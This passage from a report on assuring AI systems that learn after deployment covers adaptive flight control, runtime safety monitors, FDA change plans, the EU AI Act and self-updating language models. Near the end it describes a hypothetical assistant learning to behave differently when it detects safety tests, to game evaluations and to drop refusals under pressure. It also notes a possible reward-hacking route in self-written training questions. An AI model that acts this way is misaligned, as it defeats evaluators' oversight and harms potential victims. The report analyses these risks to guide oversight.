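The pilots adapted too. Pilot A rated the frozen stabilator 5 at first but 3 on a later day, which left the network less to improve. With learning switched on, the aircraft responded faster in pitch, and unwanted roll fell by about 30 per cent in one case. But in two of Pilot B's three flights, his corrections made the aircraft rock from side to side.

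Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the rocking to the weight that fed roll into the pitch command. They calculated that increasing one weight in the roll network would have stopped the rocking. The network didn't increase it because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, even while the aircraft was rocking. A smaller dead zone would have let the network respond, but also made it more sensitive to unimportant errors.

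In a further series of flights, software made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards, small wings near the front, responded to the angle of the airflow. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports the safety margin that remained. With a mild change and no learning, the strength of the control loop could have fallen by about 46 per cent before the aircraft became unstable. With the most severe change, a fall of 7 per cent would have been enough. Learning improved the margins in the cases where pilots tested it, but the weights kept changing while the pilots manoeuvred. The network did not measure the safety margin. It reduced the tracking error and stopped learning once that error was inside the dead zone, however thin the margin was.

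### The certification argument for freezing

The F-15 flights show why a learning aircraft is hard to certify. Without learning, the aircraft's response in small manoeuvres was practically the same at all three positions of the frozen stabilator. After learning, its responses differed from one flight to the next, because the final weights depended on how each pilot had flown. Testing the aircraft after one of Pilot A's flights would have missed the rocking that Pilot B experienced.

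*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically, states the general principle that evidence for one configuration "cannot be presumed valid after a material change", and that every claim of safety applies only to a particular system, task and environment. A new set of weights may be safe, but somebody has to show that the old evidence still applies.

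For large airliners, regulators expect a catastrophic system failure to be rarer than about once in a billion flight hours. Flight tests alone can't show this. By the 3/*f* rule, they would need three billion hours without such a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying continuously over 340 years. Certification therefore relies heavily on examining the design. Engineers trace each requirement to the software that meets it and to the tests that check it, and the tested software must be the software that flies. A model that learns in flight changes after testing, and on the F-15 its weights could be updated up to 9,600 times in two minutes.

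Aviation authorities have started with frozen models. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation, and treats them as different assurance problems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's second concept paper on machine learning, also from 2024, gave guidance for models trained before approval and left learning in operation for later. The agency's first proposed AI rules, published for comment in November 2025, built on that paper. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE likewise limited the planned first edition of its machine-learning standard, ARP6983/ED-324, to models trained before deployment. Starting with frozen models is a choice about what to address first, and none of these documents proves that in-flight learning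 can't be made safe.

### Runtime assurance: a guarantee that doesn't depend on the weights

Another approach is to leave the learning system unverified and verify the equipment around it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement called Simplex. A learning controller normally runs the system while a monitor checks for unsafe states. If the monitor detects one, a switch transfers control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified.

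Suppose a drone must never go below a certain height, which we can call the floor. The backup controller makes the drone pull up with an acceleration *a* of at least 5 metres per second squared. If the drone is descending at speed *v*, the backup can stop it above the floor as long as

height above the floor ≥ *v*² / (2*a*)

At 20 metres per second, the backup needs 40 metres. The safe region is every combination of height and speed that satisfies the formula. Ten times a second, the learner outputs a command, and the monitor calculates where the drone would be 0.1 seconds later. If the drone would still be in the safe region, the command goes through. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

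| Height now | The learner's proposal | Height after 0.1 seconds | Height the backup would then need | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 m | Keep descending at 20 m/s | 41.0 m | 40.0 m | The command goes through |
| 43 m | Speed up to 20.5 m/s | 41.0 m | 42.0 m | The backup takes over |
| 41 m | Keep descending at 20 m/s | 39.0 m | 40.0 m | The backup takes over |

In the last row, the backup takes over at 41 metres, and the drone drops 40 metres before stopping one metre above the floor. A real system would add a margin for measurement errors and switching delays.

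The proof assumes that the drone is in the safe region now and shows that it will still be there at the next check. The monitor lets a command through only if it calculates that the command will keep the drone in the region. If the monitor rejects the command, the backup acts, and engineers have verified that the backup keeps the drone in the region. So a drone that starts in the safe region stays there. The proof doesn't depend on the learner's weights, so the drone won't go below the floor even if the weights change 80 times a second or an attacker poisons them. The certificates against data poisoning, by contrast, hold only up to an assumed share of poisoned records.

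The guarantee covers only minimum safety. A badly trained learner could still waste the battery, fly to the wrong place, or cause so many handovers that the backup does most of the flying. A monitor that checked only height and speed would not have detected the F-15's rocking.

The switch also has to remove the learner's influence completely. On the X-15, taking manual control didn't disengage the MH-96, which kept moving the tail surfaces. The backup doesn't always have a safe action to take, either. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that stopping immediately can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load.

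Damage causes a more basic problem, because the formula assumes that the drone can pull up at 5 metres per second squared. If a broken control surface halves that figure, the backup needs 80 metres instead of 40, and a monitor that still uses the old number will hand over too late. Yet NASA wanted its network to handle damage. Engineers can verify the backup for a list of possible failures, but this leaves out failures that nobody listed. They can instead assume the worst failure on the list all the time, but this restricts the learner even when nothing is broken.

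The method also requires engineers to define a safe region using quantities that sensors can measure, such as height and speed. Whether a chatbot's answer is harmful cannot be defined and measured this way.

### The US Navy's framework for a classifier that retrains itself

Recognising objects in a camera image is a harder case than keeping above a floor, because no short formula separates the images a model will classify correctly from the rest. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes work on this problem at a US Navy aircraft centre. The team wanted software that could track activity on aircraft carrier decks and retrain itself as conditions changed.

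Their framework uses several image classifiers, each with two sets of weights. The reserved set stays fixed while the active set trains on new images. The active weights replace the reserved ones only under these conditions:

- A human supervisor approves, unless the operator has switched this requirement off.
- The new weights meet the safety and performance standards.
- The current weights fail the standards, or they perform worse than the new ones and the operator has chosen to maximise performance.

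The monitor acts as a release gate inside the deployed system. Nobody labels the live images, so it can't measure accuracy on them. Instead it uses trust scores, such as how similar a new image is to the training images and how far the model's top answer is ahead of its second. A separate set of test images is meant to detect forgetting. If the results fall below the requirements, the monitor can alert a person, start retraining or shut the system down.

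The experiments used small pictures of handwritten digits, rotated by different amounts, instead of carrier decks. A single classifier trained on digits rotated by up to 10 degrees correctly identified all the digits rotated by between 10 and 20 degrees, but only 22 per cent of those rotated by between 90 and 120. To detect such unfamiliar images, the researchers used an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. Its errors grew as the digits were rotated further from those in its training data.

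Goodman and colleagues then tested the retraining with classifiers that had started on rotations of up to 20 degrees. In one series of trials, retraining made no significant difference. In another, it kept accuracy up well beyond the original range, provided that the system replaced its old training images quickly. When the system replaced them slowly or didn't retrain at all, the monitor raised an alarm at rotations of 50 to 60 degrees. They attribute the difference between the series to the speed of change. But they give steps of 10 degrees for the "quickly changing" series and 5 to 20 degrees for the "slowly changing" one, so it isn't clear how much slower the latter was. Each result is the average of only three runs.

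Confidence and accuracy rose and fell together in these trials, which supports using confidence as a stand-in for accuracy. This is still risky because the framework adds images that it has labelled confidently to its own training data. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. If a classifier confidently calls it a 9, the system trains on the wrong label and may become more confident next time. The human supervisor whose approval is required could catch this, but only by looking at the images and not just the scores. The framework also includes components that predict future performance and certify that the system will stay within its requirements. Goodman and colleagues left testing those components for later work, so their results support the monitoring and some of the retraining, but not the certification.

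### What to check again after an update

Retesting an updated model alone isn't enough, because other parts of the system may depend on how the old model behaved, as the bank's payment threshold did. Zheng and colleagues recommend writing down what each component assumes about the others, including units, response times and levels of uncertainty. They want these documents to be versioned and updated along with the model, its training data and its operating conditions, so that engineers can see which assumptions need new evidence after an update.

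Suppose the drone's monitor gets its height from a learned camera model, and an update makes that model read 5 per cent too high. When the drone is 41 metres above the floor and descending at 20 metres per second, the model gives 43 metres, so the monitor lets the descent continue until its next check, 0.1 seconds later. By then the drone is at 39 metres. The backup takes over, but the drone goes one metre below the floor, even though the learning controller, the monitor and the backup have not changed. The guarantee covers changes to the controller's weights, but not changes to the weights of a model that supplies the monitor's measurements. An independent height sensor would avoid the problem. Otherwise, engineers have to measure the new model's errors and enlarge the safety margin to match.

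Engineers also have to recheck any confidence threshold that triggers an alert, because an update can make a model more confident without making it more accurate.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* extends this to hardware, calibration, communication links, the tasks people give the system, and the people themselves. Human intervention gives little protection if operators lack the time, information or authority to act. An update that shortens the warning before a handover from five seconds to two could therefore require new trials with operators, even if the model's test scores have improved. A pre-approved change plan could specify such trials, but somebody would still have to run them before the new weights went into use. Such testing is feasible for a drone that downloads an update every month, but not for a controller that changes its weights 80 times a second.

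## Approving future changes in advance: US medical devices and the EU AI Act

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. A manufacturer generally has to apply again to change an approved device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A company that retrained its model every month might need twelve new decisions a year. Since December 2022, US law has offered an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its application, and if the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for systems that continue to learn.

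### What a US change plan contains

Congress created these plans by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers every type of device. The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, confirms that the plans are optional. The agency published recommendations for AI devices in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued a new edition in August 2025. The recommendations don't bind manufacturers, but they show what reviewers expect.

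A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the manufacturer expects from it. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release the model, and it sets the pass marks in advance. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination. OpenAI's GPT-4o update shows why combinations matter, since each change had looked beneficial by itself. The FDA also suggests that manufacturers explain how they will stop anyone from maliciously adding or deleting data, and when they would roll back an update.

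The FDA accepts plans for updates that software makes automatically, which it calls continuous learning. It warns that these updates add complexity and suggests that manufacturers limit how far they can go. For example, a plan could let software move an alarm threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 but require a person to approve any value outside that range. The manufacturer should also state how often it expects to update the device, which can range from once a year or less often to continuously.

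Local updates change the device at only one hospital or for only one patient. The FDA wants the plan to specify which local conditions justify such a change. After a few years, each hospital could be running a different model under the same approval.

A plan can't change what the device is for. In a hypothetical example from the FDA, software sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. After retraining, the manufacturer finds that the model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer can't advertise this without a new application, because the plan included no tests of such predictions. Changing the plan generally requires a new application too. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

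### A plan with numbers

The FDA's example uses letters where a real plan would have numbers. Suppose the manufacturer of the intensive-care alarm fills them in as follows.

| Item | What the plan specifies |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain the model on new patients at most once a year to reduce false alarms |
| False alarms | Significantly fewer than with the original model |
| Sensitivity | At most 2 percentage points below the original model's, allowing for chance |
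| Test data | 1,200 new patients who became unstable and 6,000 who did not, from hospitals that supplied no training data |
| If an update fails | Record the failure and keep the current version |
| Not covered | Children, new kinds of sensor, predictions before instability begins |

The sensitivity rule is a non-inferiority test, which checks that a new version isn't worse than an old one by more than a set margin. The manufacturer runs both versions on the same patients and calculates

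lower limit = difference in sensitivity − 1.96 × √(*d*/*n*)

where *n* is the number of patients who became unstable and *d* is the share of them on whom the two versions disagree.

The original model flags 1,080 of the 1,200 unstable patients, or 90 per cent. The update flags 1,074, or 89.5 per cent. The versions disagree on 72 patients: only the original flags 39 of them and only the update flags the other 33. The lower limit is

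−0.005 − 1.96 × √(0.06/1,200) ≈ −0.019

The update could be up to 1.9 points worse, which is just inside the margin. Among the 6,000 stable patients, false alarms fall from 20 to 17 per cent, far more than chance would explain. The update passes, and the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA. If the update had flagged six fewer unstable patients, it could have been up to about 2.4 points worse, and the manufacturer would have had to keep the old version.

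### How ten approved updates can lose ten points

Now suppose the plan compares each update with the previous version instead of the original, and each update's true sensitivity is one point lower than the last. After ten approvals, sensitivity has fallen from 90 to 80 per cent. Each approval was correct by the test's standard, because the update was within two points of its predecessor. Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials.

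With 1,200 unstable patients in the test, an update that is one point worse has a 29 per cent chance of passing, so ten approvals would take about 34 attempts. Testing on more patients makes the problem worse, because a larger sample is enough to show that the update is within the margin. With 12,000, the same update passes 99 per cent of the time.

Retraining doesn't normally make every version worse. An update that is one point better has a 99 per cent chance of passing, so better updates are more likely to pass than worse ones. Sensitivity drifts downwards only if worse updates outnumber better ones by more than three to one. That can happen when a hospital retrains the model on records that the hospital's own successful treatments have distorted.

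Comparing every update with the original stops the decline. If each version is again one point worse than the last, the second update has only a 2.5 per cent chance of passing, and the third less than 0.1 per cent. But the original model becomes a worse standard with age. If patients change so much that the original detects only 80 per cent of cases, an update that detects 79 per cent could pass. The plan could add a fixed minimum of 88 per cent, but this might block an update that is better than the version in use. As updates accumulate, new versions also disagree with the original about more patients. If *d* doubles from 6 to 12 per cent, the test needs twice as many cases.

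The FDA recommends testing each update against both the original and the latest version. This limits the total loss in performance and catches sudden drops after earlier improvements. But performance can still slowly return to its original level. If updates raise sensitivity to 95 per cent, later ones can each lose a percentage point until sensitivity approaches the limit set by the original.

A similar chain can form between products. In *FDA AI medical device authorization pathways*, IntuitionLabs, a company that sells software services, counted FDA records and found that 96 per cent of listed AI devices had reached the market through the 510(k) procedure. The manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If that older device has a change plan, section 515C requires the manufacturer to compare its new device with the version that existed before any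 planned changes. But if the FDA later clears the changed version in a new application, manufacturers can compare other devices with that version.

### Approval rules that limit the decline

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated the effects of different approval rules over a series of updates. They compared simple rules that don't limit the overall rate of wrong approvals with two that do, BAC, which limits the number of bad approvals, and BABR, which limits their proportion. The software's performance regularly declined under the simple rules. BAC and BABR controlled the decline without substantially reducing the number of good updates approved.

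The intensive-care plan shows why the burden can be modest. Like the hospital with its daily tests, the manufacturer could divide the permitted error rate of 2.5 per cent by ten, the number of updates. This method is cruder than BAC or BABR.

| True sensitivity compared with the original | Chance of passing the ordinary test | Chance of passing the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point better | 99% | 92% |
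| The same | 81% | 51% |
| 1 point worse | 29% | 8% |
| 2 points worse | 2.5% | 0.25% |

The stricter test rejects few real improvements in sensitivity, but it rejects about half of the updates that leave sensitivity unchanged. Those updates are also valuable in this plan, which aims to reduce false alarms.

A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), points out that the earlier methods control errors only if all the data come independently from one unchanging distribution. As with the certificates against data poisoning, the guarantee is weakest where manufacturers most need updates. The paper also considers manufacturers who change how they produce updates in response to earlier results.

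### Testing on the same patients again

Labelled patient data is expensive, so a manufacturer will want to reuse its 1,200 test cases. Suppose its engineers train twenty versions, each one percentage point less sensitive than the original, and test them all on the same patients. Each version has a 29 per cent chance of passing. If the versions make unrelated errors, the chance that at least one of the twenty passes is about 83 per cent. The engineers then release the version that happened to do well on those 1,200 patients, though it would have only a 29 per cent chance of passing a test on new ones.

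Engineers can cause this without cheating. If a version fails because it misses patients with irregular heartbeats, they will naturally add such patients to the training data. The next version may do better on the irregular heartbeats in the test set without improving much elsewhere. The FDA therefore recommends keeping test data away from the developers, and asks manufacturers who reuse it how they will avoid learning too much from the results.

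Repeating a test can be a problem even when the patients are new. If the manufacturer repeats every failed test, an update that is one point worse has a 50 per cent chance of passing within two attempts. The FDA allows another test after a failure if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a faulty data transfer.

Manufacturers can reuse test data more safely if an independent team holds it and tells the engineers only whether each version passed. Even these answers reveal something. Before the tenth test, the engineers could have received any of 2⁹ = 512 sequences of results, and each might have led them to train a different version. Over ten tests, the total number of versions they might submit is

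1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023

A test set that limits the chance of a wrong approval for all 1,023 possible versions needs about 3,600 unstable patients. That is three times as many as a single test needs, but far fewer than the 12,000 needed for ten new sets. However, if the manufacturer updates once a year, the patient data will be ten years old by the last update.

### How quickly new test cases arrive

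The plan limits the manufacturer to one update a year because of the supply of new patients. If the hospitals can provide 100 reliably labelled cases of instability a month, collecting 1,200 takes a year. If one patient in twenty becomes unstable, staff have to follow 24,000 patients. The number of cases needed for an 80 per cent chance of approving an equally good update is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × *d* / margin²

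Halving the margin to one point therefore requires four times as many cases, and the next update would have to wait about four years.

Local updates take even longer to test. A hospital with ten such cases a month would need ten years to test its own version to the same standard. The manufacturer could combine evidence from several hospitals, but this assumes that an update tuned to one hospital's patients works equally well elsewhere, when local updates are meant to account for differences between hospitals.

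The manufacturer has to wait for new patient cases before it can retrain, so faster computers don't help. If it retrained every five hours, as Cursor did with Composer, it would need about 2.1 million new cases of instability a year. It would also have to keep the device's labelling up to date and assign a new identifier to each version, or about 1,750 a year.

The limit is looser for some models. When a model predicts hospital admissions, the actual outcomes are numerous and known within hours. For rare diseases, or for outcomes that treatment is meant to prevent, a manufacturer might struggle to justify even an annual update.

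### Few devices have plans

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found that 43 (5.4 per cent) of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that they consider this a possible "missed opportunity". Manufacturers with different levels of experience could get plans approved, but the researchers couldn't identify why others had not tried.

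The number of devices with plans is rising in radiology, which has most of the AI devices. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint with data to April 2026, counted 34 radiology AI devices with plans, including 22 that the FDA cleared in 2025. There seems to be no complete count for late 2026. The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries on 5 September, according to IntuitionLabs, but the agency says the list isn't comprehensive.

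There also seems to be no public record of an authorised device that changes its own weights while in use. Typical planned changes include retraining on more data and support for additional equipment. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. Its developers retrained a frozen model and tested it on patients whose data they had not used for training. The new version had to meet the original targets for overall sensitivity and specificity, and in subgroups of patients it could not be worse than the previous version by more than a set margin. This is periodic retraining with strict tests before release, much like the starting point aviation authorities have chosen.

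### A workable compromise or an impossible forecast

*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, argues that change plans make regulation more efficient without weakening oversight of patient safety. It warns that without such plans, patients could be using older versions while improvements wait for regulatory review. Fibresolve supports this view, because its update had a clear purpose and its developers could specify in advance how they would measure success.

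The main objection is that nobody can list every change that training might cause. If a plan for the intensive-care alarm sets limits only on overall sensitivity and false alarms, nobody may notice that an update performs badly on patients with pacemakers. If the test set contains twelve such patients and the update misses all of them, overall sensitivity falls by at most one point. The update could pass every test in the plan and still be dangerous for these patients. The FDA recommends testing high-risk subgroups, but a plan can include only the subgroups that its writers have thought of.

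This objection is strongest for continuous learning. When a manufacturer applies, the versions that automatic updates will produce don't exist yet, so the FDA can only approve the procedure for creating and testing them. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that a plan "is not blanket permission for autonomous learning". Plans work best for devices with a narrow task and a measurable outcome. If a system can fail in thousands of unrelated ways, checking a few pass marks leaves most of them untested.

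### How the EU AI Act treats systems that keep learning

The EU AI Act places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems. These include most AI medical devices, as well as systems for listed purposes such as hiring and credit scoring. The Act excludes systems that detect financial fraud from the credit category, so the bank's fraud model from earlier would probably not count as high-risk. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements.

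Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. An unplanned retraining therefore doesn't automatically require a new assessment. If a credit model retrains and remains as accurate, robust and well documented as before, its provider can argue that compliance is unaffected.

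For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) also exempts changes that the provider determined in advance. The provider must have described these changes, to both the system and its performance, in the technical documentation for the original assessment. The system must still meet all the other requirements after a planned change.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed this description must be. A provider could write "the model retrains weekly on new applicants and its accuracy may vary", or it could set out data checks, minimum scores and rollback rules like those in the intensive-care plan. Only the second would give an assessor something to test. "Substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in EU medical device law, so a company that makes medical AI has to judge the same update under two sets of rules.

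### Feedback loops, poisoning and monitoring in the Act

Under Article 15(4), providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must deal with any feedback loops that remain. This clearly covers a hiring model that rejects women and then trains on a workforce of men. It fits the hospital loop less well, because the alerts there were correct and the treatment that followed distorted the records. A regulator might still object to the declining accuracy, since Article 15 also covers accuracy.

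Article 15(5) requires protection against attackers who exploit a system's weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning. The Act uses "model poisoning" for attacks on pre-trained components used in training, such as a language model downloaded from another company. This differs from both meanings discussed earlier, corruption through bad data and tampering with weight updates. The article refers to "unauthorised third parties". A user who gives dishonest ratings through a feedback button has permission to rate answers, but not to manipulate the system, so a court might have to decide whether the wording covers that user.

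Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after release. They must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime and use it to check that the system still complies. For a model that keeps learning, this monitoring could also show whether changes have stayed within the limits declared in advance.

Engineers have proposed software that would do part of this automatically, for instance by blocking a release when a model misses a safety threshold. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of such tools. Many described designs or prototypes, and fewer tested them in realistic conditions. The tools rarely connected live monitoring with a record of how the model was made, who was responsible for it and whether it complied with the law. A provider might therefore detect falling accuracy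 but be unable to show which data caused it or who approved the release.

These requirements don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). European standards bodies also missed their 2025 deadline for the technical standards, and the first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025. Once the EU has formally recognised a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Without one, the provider has to work out for itself what counts as an adequate defence against poisoning or feedback loops.

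### Who decides and who sees the evidence

| | US change plans | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries out the first assessment | The FDA | An independent assessor for most medical AI; the provider itself for most listed uses |
| Who first judges whether an update fits the plan | The manufacturer | The provider |
| What triggers a new assessment | A significant change that is not in the plan or that the manufacturer did not make according to it | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or one that alters the intended purpose |
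| What the public can see | A summary of the plan, and labelling for the current version | Instructions for users, but not the full technical documentation |

The biggest difference is in the first row. A US manufacturer has to convince the FDA that its pass marks are reasonable before it can use them. A European company that makes hiring software can usually write and assess its own description of future changes, although authorities can demand the documents later.

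Once a plan is in place, both systems rely on the company to apply it honestly. In the intensive-care example, the update passed by a tenth of a percentage point. If the engineers had tried twenty versions on the same patients, that result would mean much less, but a doctor reading the new label would not know. An inspector could find out from the company's records if the engineers had kept the results of the nineteen versions they didn't release.

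The public summaries of US plans leave out much of what outsiders would need to judge the plans. Dabek and colleagues found that 72 per cent of the summaries reported all four elements they looked for: the planned changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would learn of updates. Summaries for radiology devices did not mention continuous performance monitoring or the amount of drift that would trigger retraining. The preprint on radiology devices calls for the FDA to require standard reporting of these controls before approving a plan.

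## Language models that keep updating their own weights

A predetermined change plan depends on people deciding what a model will learn next. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method developed at MIT that gives part of that decision to the model. The model writes its own training notes and then trains on them.

### SEAL's two loops

In the inner loop, the model reads a passage, for example about a bridge, and writes a list of things that follow from it, such as that ships taller than 40 metres can't pass underneath. The software trains the model on the passage and the list, then asks it questions about the bridge without showing it either one.

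The outer loop trains the model to write more useful notes. For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five sets of notes. The software trained three temporary copies of the model on each set and, for each passage, kept the set whose copies answered the most questions correctly. It then trained the original model to write notes like the 50 sets it had kept. One round took 750 short training runs (50 × 5 × 3), or about six hours on two large graphics processors, and Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds.

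The experiment tested Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on 974 questions about 200 new passages. The model could not see the passages while answering.

| What the model trained on | Correct answers after training on one passage | Correct answers after training on all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own notes, without the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
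| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own notes, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The model's notes clearly helped, but its lead over GPT-4.1 in the middle column is about seven questions out of 974. The wording of the request also mattered as much as the outer loop. When asked to rewrite each passage in several ways, the untrained model reached 49.4 per cent without the outer loop, and two rounds of the loop raised this to 55.6.

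In a second experiment, a model with a billion weights worked on visual puzzles from a collection called ARC. It chose training settings instead of writing notes, deciding, for example, how fast to learn and whether to add rotated copies of the example grids. After the outer loop, 72.5 per cent of its choices led to a correct solution, compared with 20 per cent before. The test used only eight puzzles with five attempts at each, so 29 of 40 attempts succeeded. An opinion piece in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, presented this in 2026 as solving over 70 per cent of the puzzles. Zweiger and colleagues had also picked puzzles that the model could solve with the best known settings, which is why those settings scored 100 per cent. The result shows that a model can learn to choose good settings, but it gives little indication of how many ARC puzzles such a model could solve.

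The outer loop needs questions with known answers for every training passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these questions too. It could then learn from unlabelled text, but it could also raise its score by writing easy questions, which would be another case of reward hacking.

All these results come from separate updates or one large one. A model that keeps learning has to absorb one update after another, so the researchers also fed SEAL a series of passages and retested it on the earlier ones after each update. Performance on the earlier passages declined gradually but didn't collapse. SEAL contains nothing designed to prevent forgetting.

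### Self-distillation, a method that forgets less

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, worked on the forgetting. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce an expert's answer word for word, including habits of style that have nothing to do with the new skill. Their method uses the same model in two roles. The "teacher" sees a question together with an expert's answer, and the "student" sees only the question. The student writes its own answer, and training makes that answer more like what the teacher would have written. In its basic form the loss is

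loss = average of log [*P*(answer; question) / *P*(answer; question, expert's answer)]

over answers that the student itself produces. (In practice a closely related measure worked better.) The student therefore practises on text that it was already likely to write. The teacher also stays fairly close to the original model. On a dataset about using software tools, its answers differed from the original model's by 0.68 nats, a unit of difference between probability distributions, while ordinary fine-tuning produced a difference of 1.26.

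The table shows the results of training a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to answer chemistry questions. The last column averages the scores on six tests of earlier abilities, including the two tests in the preceding columns.

| | Chemistry | Following instructions | General knowledge | Average of earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1 | 74.3 | 71.7 | 65.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.2 | 35.3 | 64.6 | 53.4 |
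| Self-distillation | 70.2 | 66.8 | 70.7 | 64.5 |

Self-distillation also let one model learn three skills in turn without losing the earlier ones, whereas ordinary fine-tuning damaged each skill once training on the next began.

The method takes about two and a half times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, and it did worse on a model with 3 billion weights, because small models acting as teachers make poor use of the examples they are shown. It also needs good examples. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from noisy examples or users' conversations to future work, so their results don't cover a chatbot that learns from whatever people type. If an attacker supplied the answer that should come from an expert, the teacher would train the model on what the attacker wrote.

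### Whether any leading developer does this now

No leading developer is publicly known to update a general chatbot's weights while people talk to it. Transformer reported in early 2026 that companies freeze their leading models' weights at release, and Mint wrote later that year that AI labs had yet to ship models that learn continuously. Cursor came closest with its five-hour cycle, but it still trained each checkpoint separately and tested it before release.

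Outsiders can't easily confirm whether a deployed language model keeps updating its own weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that companies reveal little about how often they update their models. A developer could replace a checkpoint every night under the same product name, and a user who noticed a change might attribute it to chance.

Writers disagree about what is holding companies back. Mint's columnist suspects safety concerns. SEAL's forgetting suggests the technology isn't ready either. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, was less impressed by that winter's advances. He told Transformer that Google's much-discussed Nested Learning design probably just made models forget a little less.

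### The argument that evaluations expire

If companies do start updating weights during use, the results of their pre-release tests will gradually stop applying to the product. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes this argument using CodeBot, the hypothetical coding assistant from the beginning of this report. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security holes and writes secure code by default. It then starts to learn from its users, and two things change over the next six months.

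Updating CodeBot's weights can change both what it can do and what it refuses to do. Training on security researchers' legitimate discussions of vulnerabilities makes it better at exploiting them. Some users also object to refusals, saying for instance that they need an attack program to test their own company's network, and most of them are telling the truth. If CodeBot trains on user satisfaction, it learns that complying after an objection usually pleases people, and it refuses less.

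Rewarding user satisfaction makes this problem worse than the example suggests. Suppose 100 users object to a refusal, and 97 are honest developers while three are criminals. If CodeBot gives in, all 100 are satisfied, so the three harmful answers enter the training data as successes. More data of this kind won't help, because user satisfaction doesn't measure harm to the criminals' victims.

The initiative also imagines that CodeBot learns to recognise the style of safety tests and behaves more cautiously during them. Repeating the tests might then measure only how it behaves when tested. If the operator also trains CodeBot on the test conversations, it could learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. An operator can keep its own test sessions out of the training data, but an outside evaluator who uses ordinary accounts to avoid special treatment can't ask for this without revealing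 those accounts.

Yejin Choi, a computer scientist quoted in Transformer, says that students of machine learning are taught never to mix training and testing, but a model that learns after release mixes them. Mint's columnist writes that regulators often judge a model's risk by its size or by the computing power used to train it. A small model that keeps learning could become much more capable in one field without crossing regulators' thresholds for either.

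### What harmless training does to earlier behaviour

CodeBot is a thought experiment, and the Oxford argument includes no measurements. But experiments can test its claims that ordinary training on one subject changes a model's behaviour on others, and that it weakens refusals in particular.

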